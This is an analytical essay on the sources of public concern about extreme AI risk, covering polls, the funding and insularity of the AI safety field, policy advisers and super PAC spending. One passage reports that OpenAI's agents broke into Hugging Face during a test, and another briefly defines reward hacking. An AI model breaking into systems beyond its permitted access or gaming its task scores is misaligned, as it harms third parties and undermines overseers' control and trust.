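That is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' complaint, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence against the version about institutions, which have limited time and space. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has one less afternoon for facial recognition, and a newspaper can fit only a few stories on its front page. An experiment with headlines can't measure that tradeoff. It also can't show the effect of months of repeated coverage, since each participant saw only a few headlines and answered straight away.

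### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries in the first half of that year. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In India it was 19%.

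Ipsos found a similar divide with a different question in its 2024 *AI Monitor*, which asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who said yes was 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States.

People often cite such results in arguments about extreme AI risk, but Pew asked about AI in daily life and Ipsos asked about products and services. Someone can like AI products and still think that a superintelligent system might escape control. Ipsos also warns that its online samples in countries such as China, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, so rural Chinese people may not share the enthusiasm of 83% of its Chinese respondents. The surveys do show that general unease about AI, which is common in America,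 is much rarer in several Asian countries. Supporting a claim that the whole world shares the American worry would require asking about extinction or loss of control, in the same words, in each country.

A Russian poll of November 2026 addressed AI risk more directly. The pollster Russian Field and the magazine *Naked Science* asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated, a wording that treats both answers as reasonable. Of those polled, 18% said the fears were definitely justified, 41% said probably justified, 31% said exaggerated, and 10% couldn't say. Loss of control needn't mean extinction, but 59% is a clear majority in a country that has no frontier developer and where American congressional hearings aren't daily news. Older Russians were much more likely to think the fears justified, at 68% of those over 60 compared with 49% of those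 under 30. In the United States, young adults are no less concerned than older ones, and in 2026 Pew found for the first time that most adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited about AI.

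## How concentrated are the money and people behind AI risk work?

Most Americans say AI worries them, but very few people worldwide work on extreme AI risk for a living. The AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 2025 staff did technical research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, and about 500 worked on policy and other non-technical matters. The UCL team's list of people who had written AI papers had 150 times as many names as the field had staff in 2025.

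### How many people, and how they get in

The 1,100 are staff at organisations that describe their own work as AI safety. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a machine-written wiki that gives the same total, counts 68 technical organisations. The total is probably too low. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it undercounted that centre and left out many Chinese groups. The wiki also cites a broader estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity with roots in effective altruism. That estimate includes researchers at AI companies and universities and comes to "several thousand people", fewer than a single large university employs.

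The field's best-known offices are in and around San Francisco, London, Oxford and Washington. Newcomers often start with its web forums or an online course, then apply for a fellowship. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, pairs them with experienced researchers for several months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. That is about twice the number who had full-time jobs in the field in 2025, so unless the field is hiring much faster than that count suggests, many fellows will end up elsewhere. Researchers worried about existential risk built this intellectual community outside academia, and according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

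The leaders of this small field have known each other for a long time. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. Campos and Schiff compare these ties to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. The friendships give the field unusual access to the companies, but they may also make its funders reluctant to pay for work that the companies would find hostile.

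### One large donor

The money is more concentrated than the people. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to AI risk work, according to Campos and Schiff. These grants paid for conferences, academic work and the training of young researchers, kept MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute running, and helped start new organisations.

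The newest figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants. It estimates that annual giving will rise between 2025 and 2026 from $400 million to $1 billion at Coefficient, from $60 million to $350 million at Longview Philanthropy, from $30 million to $100 million at Macroscopic, and from nothing to $250 million at the OpenAI Foundation. Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice because one funder gave it to another.

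| Period | Largest donor's grants | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | $330 million | Weiss-Blatt's total of $500 million | 66% |
| 2025 | $400 million | $490 million from the four funders | 82% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | $1.7 billion from the same four | 59% |

The 2025 and 2026 shares are probably a little too high, since other funders also give to AI safety. The 2023 share is even less certain because its grants and total come from different sources, which may not cover the same years or projects. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, also machine-written, gives the donor's share of outside funding as about 60% but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. It also says the donor spent only about $50 million on AI safety in 2024. Grants may really have risen eightfold in 2025, but differences in what the sources count as AI safety could explain much of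 the gap.

Few people decide where this money goes. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient has about 70 staff working on AI safety, Longview 13 and the OpenAI Foundation two, so about 85 people are responsible for an expected $1.6 billion. Coefficient made 226 grants in 2025, averaging nearly $1.8 million each. It usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, which gives its staff more influence over what the field works on.

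### The half-billion-dollar claim

Weiss-Blatt claimed in her review of 2023 for Techdirt that effective altruism had funded an "x-risk machine" with half a billion dollars. The sum is plausible as a total over many years, since Open Philanthropy's grants alone would account for two thirds of it.

She later wrote in a post on X, reproduced in *Test Information Space*, that her $500 million figure and another total of $883 million had both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion by her estimate. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump, cited her research when he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Coefficient alone now expects to give $1 billion in a single year.

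Adding the institute's $665 million is a problem, though, because it mixes money a charity held with grants Open Philanthropy had made. The larger total also weakens the idea of a single dominant funder, because Open Philanthropy's $330 million is only about 28% of it.

The word "machine" is harder to defend than the sum because it suggests a publicity campaign, when much of the money paid for research and training. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, whose products did more than any charity to speed up the AI race. People in the field still argue about that grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed, while defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over the company's approach to safety.

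Open Philanthropy rejected Sacks's account. One of its staff has written that the organization generally supports technological progress but treats superhuman AI as an exception, like nuclear weapons and synthetic pathogens.

### Governments, companies and new donors

These totals cover only charitable grants. They leave out government institutes, the companies' own safety teams and political spending.

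Including government and company spending would greatly reduce Coefficient's share. Suppose that governments spend $300 million on extreme AI risk in 2026 and companies spend $1 billion. The total would rise from $1.7 billion to $3 billion, and Coefficient's share would fall from 59% to 33%. Both amounts are invented, because governments rarely separate extreme risk from ordinary cybersecurity and companies don't publish comparable budgets. The companies' real figure could easily be higher. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety in its sample week. If all its AI research computing cost $10 billion a year, another invented figure, 6% would be worth $600 million, more than Coefficient gave to the whole field in 2025.

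Company safety teams work for the firms whose models they examine, and some of those firms have founders who came from the AI safety field. Including these teams in a total for AI risk funding therefore doesn't necessarily add independent money.

The new donors are also close to the industry. The OpenAI Foundation is tied to OpenAI, and employees of AI companies have pledged shares to charity. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, estimates that the pledged shares could be worth well over $100 billion once the companies go public. That estimate depends on high share prices and covers every kind of charity, but if 1% of it went to AI safety in one year, it would match what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* describes a similar argument in the Financial Times,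 that AI investments have revived effective altruism after one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud.

Some effective altruists are uncomfortable that groups meant to monitor AI companies may soon depend on donations from Anthropic's staff. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would be less credible if his employees funded them.

Concern about extreme AI risk has spread much further than the willingness to fund work on it, and few donors come from outside these circles. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been involved for a long time, and that the attention AI now receives has not yet brought in much money from newly concerned people.

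### Who writes papers with whom

AI ethics researchers study present harms such as bias and unaccountable decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often ethics researchers write papers with people who worry about extinction.

The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It selected those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "loss of control", or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score is the share of its matching terms that come from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. By this method, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and only 609 were mixed.

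Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking people who have written a paper together. They excluded anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. They found that 83.1% of links join two people in the same field. Their separate figures for safety and ethics authors imply that about 47% of links join two safety authors, 36% join two ethics authors and 17% cross between the fields. If authors chose co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would cross.

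This probably exaggerates the divide. The percentages are consistent only if every link joins authors assigned to one side or the other, but 51% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The calculation must therefore either leave out the mixed authors or assign each to a side, and both methods hide some of the people who connect the fields.

The study's best-known result concerns shortest paths, the routes between two authors that use the fewest links. In a simple example, five safety authors have all written with one another, and so have five ethics authors. Nobody in one group has written with anybody in the other, but Lena has written with all ten. The shortest path between each of the 25 pairs of a safety author and an ethics author has two links and runs through Lena. Without her, no path would connect the groups.

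In Roytburg and Miller's network, the 1% of authors with the most links (about 46 people) carry 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9%, so most of the 58% comes from a few prolific authors who connect everybody, whatever they study. When they instead rewired the links at random but let each author keep the same number, the figure fell to 38.3%.

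Another of their measures is better evidence of a divide between the fields, though a modest one. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% after they shuffled the labels.

None of this shows what the authors believe. The map would look the same whether all ten of Lena's co-authors feared extinction or none did. Researchers who write about "reward hacking", in which an AI system earns a high score by cheating at its task, don't necessarily think that AI threatens humanity. Roytburg and Miller didn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and robotics, so we can't tell whether this pair is unusually separate.

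Their data offer some evidence against the idea of a tiny network. They found 9,634 authors whose papers in the sample were all about safety, nearly nine times the number of staff in the 2025 count. Most had written only one such paper, but a good deal of safety research comes from people outside the field's own organisations.

### How members come to share beliefs

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues describe an imagined but typical career in the field. A computer science student joins a group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers web forums about AI and the future of humanity. She decides to spend her career reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time.

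By the end of the story, the same community has influenced her reading, her choice of career and her idea of what counts as good research, though nobody has deceived her. Ahmed's team argues that the field's activities reinforce one another in this way. Career advice directs people to jobs, forecasts put numbers on what members expect, research papers turn those expectations into technical problems, and prizes reward people for working on them. Members then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

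Most professions train their members in a similar way. Medical students, for example, learn from people who already hold the beliefs they teach. This makes agreement among members weaker evidence for their beliefs, though it doesn't make those beliefs false. Outside checks would help, but Campos and Schiff note that much of the research on AI risk appears on forums without formal peer review. They also relay a description of the field as a "near-monoculture".

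Ahmed's team also credits money with spreading these ideas. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed large sums to groups that shared them, then dissolved that year when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. The community survived the loss of this major donor, but that doesn't show whether it could survive losing its largest one.

### What the field's leaders expect

In February 2026, shortly before a Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The latest median in ESPAI, a survey of AI researchers, was 10%.

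The comparison is rough. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, and set a deadline, while ESPAI's general question covered only AI and had no deadline. The broader scope should raise the summit's answers, and the deadline should lower them. The samples differ even more, because ESPAI surveys AI researchers of every kind, while the summit was for people who lead work on existential risk, a career rarely chosen by people who think the risk is tiny.

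The difference is clearest at the low end of the range. A quarter of the AI researchers who responded to ESPAI gave 1% or less, but the lowest of the 59 published answers from the summit was 5%.

The leaders still disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 5% to 95% and the middle half falling between 14% and 50%. When asked where the field should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 named the risk of people using AI to seize power. On average, they slightly favoured putting less effort into the risk of AI itself taking over, which is surprising because critics accuse them of being obsessed with it.

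One critic from inside the field wrote that the summit's guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He complained that the organisers had created an echo chamber by inviting like-minded people, recommending essays on AI-assisted takeovers by prominent members, and then reporting that the guests were worried about such takeovers. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, and that their views varied widely.

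### Insiders on insularity

People within the field often complain that it is insular. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Transformer reports that their most frequent complaints were that the community was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives, because its actions often look the same as a deliberate pursuit of power. Daniel Filan of METR, which tests AI models, said that something would seem to have gone wrong if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies.

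Transformer adds that the field has few women, particularly in technical jobs, and few people AI already harms, such as victims of deepfakes. For years, people in the field saw little point in talking to the public because they expected a small group of very capable people to solve the problem with enough money and computing power.

The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that a broader movement would be better. He told Transformer that the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulating AI. He worries that a popular movement would take up causes that draw crowds, such as opposition to data centres, and stop campaigning on the risk of extinction.

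Another defence is that new fields usually begin with few funders. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of early molecular biology in the 1930s, and people don't now dismiss that subject as a rich family's obsession. Campos and Schiff explain that when the first large grants for AI safety arrived, there were no degree courses, recognised qualifications or track records to judge applicants by. Funding the field therefore meant taking a chance on unproven people, which few donors were willing to do.

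That explains the situation in 2016 better than in 2026, when AI is one of the most discussed subjects in the world and a single donor may still provide more than half of the charitable money. The comparison with biology is also imperfect, because biologists could test their ideas in a laboratory, whereas a donor can't observe whether a grant has made extinction less likely. Campos and Schiff point out that funders have to rely on indirect signs, and that their choice of signs depends on what they already think about AI. If the largest donor has misjudged the problem, much of the field could follow that donor for years before anyone noticed.

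In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded" and argued that more donors would help build a more effective coalition.

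## Did the network create the wider concern, or did events?

A few donors pay for most of the charitable work on extreme AI risk, but that doesn't show that they made anyone else worry. A critic who thinks they did has to show how the grants changed somebody's mind. Politico came closest in 2023, when it reported on the people advising the US and British governments.

### Advisers in Washington and London

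Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) focuses on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that places technology specialists in government offices and pays their salaries. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows in 2022. By autumn 2023, more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a fellow in their office.

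Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside advice that Congress relied on. It gave $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and in spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed contacts a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff. In September he testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

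Most of this is undisputed. Politico took the fellows' jobs from Horizon's website, and RAND confirmed the email but said the plan wasn't final. The dispute is over whether the fellows changed what senators thought. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme has no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and doesn't steer them to particular offices. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator makes his own decisions, and Young's said his fellow did little on AI. The evidence on screening is mixed. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity".

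Critics also suspected a commercial interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large grant, its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the rules would burden those companies most, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his charitable work. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing, which is weak evidence that his company was not behind the plan.

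In Britain the tone changed faster. A government paper of March 2023 dismissed existential risk from AI as high impact but low probability. Within six months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was using the phrase "existential risk" in speeches and had announced a safety summit and a taskforce. The taskforce was led by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI". Three of its four new partner organisations had received money from effective altruist donors. An anonymous researcher claimed that effective altruists were "scrambling" to join the taskforce. The government denied that the movement had shaped its policy.

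Policymakers in Washington listened to the network, but Congress never passed the licensing scheme it wanted, and Trump's executive order later ruled out mandatory licences. The network's influence lasted longer in London. Hogarth's taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, and commentators credit a letter from the institute, together with a cyberattack on a government department, with changing Andy Burnham's mind in 2026. If they are right, people who entered government in 2023 helped to alarm a different prime minister three years later, though it took the cyberattack as well.

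Both sides agree that outsiders had such an opening because Congress had very few staff who understood AI. Haas expected officials to rely on an epistemic community in this situation. The shortage would have given an opening to any organised group of experts, whether or not its views were right.

### The charge that money changed public opinion

Politico's critics thought the network was influencing officials. Investors and Trump officials later made the much larger claim that it had turned the whole American public against AI. Marc Andreessen's remark about "dark money" and David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" are examples of this claim. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited the Ipsos survey in which people in China were far more positive about AI than Americans, and that he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

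This doesn't work, because Canadians in the same survey answered almost exactly as Americans did, and in Pew's survey Italians were as worried as Americans. Sacks would need to show that the donors had campaigned as heavily in those countries, or explain why people there reached the same view without the propaganda. China differs from all three countries in many ways besides charitable grants, including what its media may publish.

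Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised another objection to Roytburg's argument. Most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and losing their jobs, are not the ones the donors pay people to write about. If a campaign to frighten the public about extinction had created the wider concern, people would probably worry more about extinction than about work.

Estimates of the money have also become too broad to be useful. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) cites a conservative group's figure of $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking.

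Some of the money does go to persuasion. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. These states have about 30 million people, so the budget is at most about 27 cents per person. Comparing opinion there with opinion in neighbouring states, before and after the advertisements, would be a fair test of how much such spending changes people's views.

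### Hinton, Bengio and the machines themselves

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades and could judge what they could do without relying on a foundation. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, but no longer thought so. One technical reason was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which human brains can't do.

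Yoshua Bengio's change of mind is more revealing, because he had known the network's arguments for years. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", but became seriously alarmed only in early 2023, after seeing from ChatGPT how quickly the field was moving. A few months of ChatGPT had affected him more than eight years of knowing the arguments. But the arguments helped him interpret what he saw. Yann LeCun, who watched the same progress but did not interpret it that way, was not alarmed.

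The events since then have been hard to dismiss as publicity. AI systems have learned to do much longer research tasks, and in summer 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No donor arranged the break-in, and it embarrassed OpenAI, which had every reason to prevent it. Dario Amodei, who in 2023 thought a pause made little sense, cited the incident in an essay calling for a slower pace. He has close ties to the network (Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and former roommate), so the essay isn't evidence that an outsider was persuaded, but it does show that an event changed what an insider was willing to ask for.

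Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge, gave an insider's version of this account in 2023. He said groups like his had lobbied the British government for years, but he doubted they had got better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse."

### Does concern follow money or events?

Worry should have risen as the grants grew if money drove it, or jumped after events if they did. November 2022 comes close to a natural experiment. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that month, costing the field one of its largest donors, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI then rose sharply. It stayed roughly level from August 2023, even though the field's funding appears to have grown severalfold in 2025.

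That suggests events drove the concern, but only for general unease about AI, which Pew's question measures. No poll has tracked Americans' views on extinction with the same wording since before 2022. The repeated questions also showed no clear jump in concern after the break-ins of summer 2026, though we would expect one if events were the cause.

Neither explanation fully fits AI researchers. Their median answer to ESPAI's general question stayed the same after ChatGPT's release and then doubled by December 2024, with no famous incident to explain it. They may have been responding to steady progress in their own field, which would count as a less prominent kind of event. A survey of the same population after summer 2026 would help, but AI Impacts has not published one.

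The network's influence is hardest to separate from the effect of events in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter about a week later. The letter would have had little force without GPT-4, but it led to more headlines about extinction than the release would have produced alone. The Zurich experiments found that such headlines make readers more concerned about catastrophe, at least immediately, so the letter probably raised concern beyond what GPT-4 would have caused by itself, though nobody can say by how much.

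### The new allies and their ties

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke from the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) puts the audience at nearly 300, while the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, claims more than 650 participants. Both figures could be right, since the assembly lasted all day. The institute presumably paid for the event, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, names no other sponsor. The cost isn't public.

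Attack of the Fanboy reports that the institute had also led the drafting of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) over several meetings, the last in New Orleans in January. Participants included a large teachers' union, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to the declaration's website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. Without the institute, this particular alliance would probably not exist.

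The allies did not necessarily get their worries from the institute. Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control and wanted a treaty with China. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi that safety should matter as much as innovation, and cited an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data as an example of progress. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after using a chatbot, came to argue for protecting children. They agree that AI companies have too much freedom, and most of them would have a reason to say so even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

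Sanders has taken up the extinction argument. At the end of April he held a discussion on Capitol Hill with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger, whose research Open Philanthropy has supported, and two Chinese scholars, according to Pekingnology. The sceptical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 called this a stop on his "descent into doomerism". But Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that he had spoken at length about existential risk a month earlier, when he proposed halting new data centres. It also quotes his adviser Faiz Shakir accusing AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Sanders seems to accept the network's argument even though his staff distrust the network.

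On the right, the ties are closer and involve money. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the origins of Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI companies. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's programme, developed the idea in 2025 with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety. The centre's staff registered the organisation in January 2026 and the centre lent it money, which it had not yet repaid that summer. Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol in 2021, became its chair in April. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

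In May more than 60 Trump allies signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. A Future of Life Institute staff member signed alongside Bannon, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Some Trump supporters called the group "astroturf", a lobby disguised as a grassroots movement. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken nothing from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was. The group may have taken nothing from him directly, but Open Philanthropy, which he funds, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, so some of his money may have reached her indirectly.

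The network helped to build Humans First, but the protesters had their own grievance, so "astroturf" describes the organisation better than the people who turned out. When Humans First held a national day of protest in July, Transformer found more than 30 people standing in smoke and heavy rain outside a municipal building in New Jersey. They had come to stop a data centre, and none of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name.

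Religious leaders look more independent. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025, days after his election, that he had chosen his name partly because of the challenge AI poses to human dignity and labour. He later issued an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Future of Life Institute runs a programme for religious groups and reported a visit to the pope in its November 2026 newsletter, after the encyclical came out.

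The field's vocabulary has still reached the Vatican. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes a July 2026 gathering of Nobel laureates at the Vatican that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes the declaration's demand to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" that people can't monitor or halt. Hardly anyone outside AI research used that phrase ten years ago. Its use here suggests where the argument came from, but doesn't prove that the network persuaded the laureates, since the companies now use the phrase too.

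Evidence about national-security officials is thin. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the declaration. Jason Matheny oversaw technology and security policy in Joe Biden's White House, but he had already founded the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, and he went on to run RAND. Careers like his can make it hard to say who is outside the network. Assessments by career intelligence officers would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish them.

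### Washington after January 2025

If the concern depended on the network's access to power, it should have faded in 2025. Trump made Sacks his adviser and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Official language changed within weeks, as JD Vance's speech in Paris showed, and in June the government removed "safety" from its AI institute's name. How seriously the federal government took extreme AI risk therefore depended heavily on who held office.

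Concern did not fade elsewhere. Americans were as uneasy about AI at the end of the year as at the beginning, and by October a majority told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. California and New York passed their laws on frontier AI that same year. This is evidence against a purely top-down account, though the network still had allies in the states. Campaign groups that favour AI safeguards later supported Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote those laws.

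The test is seriously flawed because the network lost its access in Washington but kept its money, staff and contacts in the companies. Testing whether concern would survive without the network would require those to disappear too, for long enough that people stopped repeating what they had already heard.

The administration's tone shifted in 2026. That summer, Transformer reported that Sacks had stepped back to an advisory role and that the government had put export controls on models it considered dangerous. The network hadn't recovered its old position in Washington, so events and voters' hostility to the industry more likely caused the shift.

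### The money on the other side

People who want light regulation have a network of their own. Leading the Future is a group of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It wants a single national rulebook for AI that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures, published within days of the November election:

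| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Stan cites a tracker's lower count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The difference is partly due to scope, since Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Public First's total is also self-reported.

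Anthropic is Public First's best-known backer. In February it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit advocacy group at the centre of the network, and cited the risk of systems acting outside their users' control as one of its reasons (Anthropic, 2026). It announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Neither gift may be used to elect candidates, though money for public education can free other donations for campaigning. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Including the July gift, Anthropic's share is at most about 40%. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings that Amodei personally gave Public First's network $1 million.

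Leading the Future's funding is at least as concentrated as AI safety giving. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million, then withdrew from a second gift of the same size after his own staff protested. He, Andreessen and Horowitz account for $75 million, or 54%, of the $140 million the group said donors had committed. Coefficient's share of AI safety giving is similar. Transformer reported that Sacks, who complained of a billion-dollar conspiracy, gave his blessing to a separate pro-industry group that planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total political giving in this election cycle at $116 million.

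We therefore can't conclude that one side is right just because a few rich people fund the other. But the donors' motives differ. Investors in AI companies stand to gain directly from lighter rules, while most of Coefficient's grants bring its donors no obvious profit. That contrast is weaker for Public First, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in the rules.

Neither side gained much from its largest spending. Bores lost his New York primary despite Public First's $15 million, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's high success rate comes largely from backing candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks'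 direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The industry had more than $100 million, the president's support and products that millions of people use, but two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll still said AI would do society more harm than good. Since that much money didn't make AI popular, an $8 million advertising campaign in five states is unlikely to have turned voters against it. The comparison isn't exact, because Leading the Future was trying to win seats rather than change minds about AI.

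### What the network supplied

The basic argument predates the network. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". The field's researchers and donors added decades of detailed work on how this might happen, a vocabulary for it, and people whose job was to explain it. When ministers and senators wanted advice in 2023, those people were ready to give it, while critics with other priorities had far fewer staff present.

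The network supplied much less of the audience. ChatGPT, data centres, fear for jobs and dislike of the companies made the public receptive, and most of that public cares about matters the donors rarely fund. Transformer calls AI safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. The network has had more success in bringing together people who were already angry, and in getting politicians such as Sanders to add extinction to their complaints.

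If the network had vanished in 2022, Hinton would probably still have been alarmed, since his reasons came from his own work, and Americans would still dislike data centres. But Britain might well not have held a summit on AI safety, and the break-in at Hugging Face might have been seen as just a very bad cybersecurity failure, with far fewer people asking what more capable agents would do. If the network had kept all its money but AI had stopped improving in 2021, its members would still be writing to one another on their forums, but very few senators would have heard of them.
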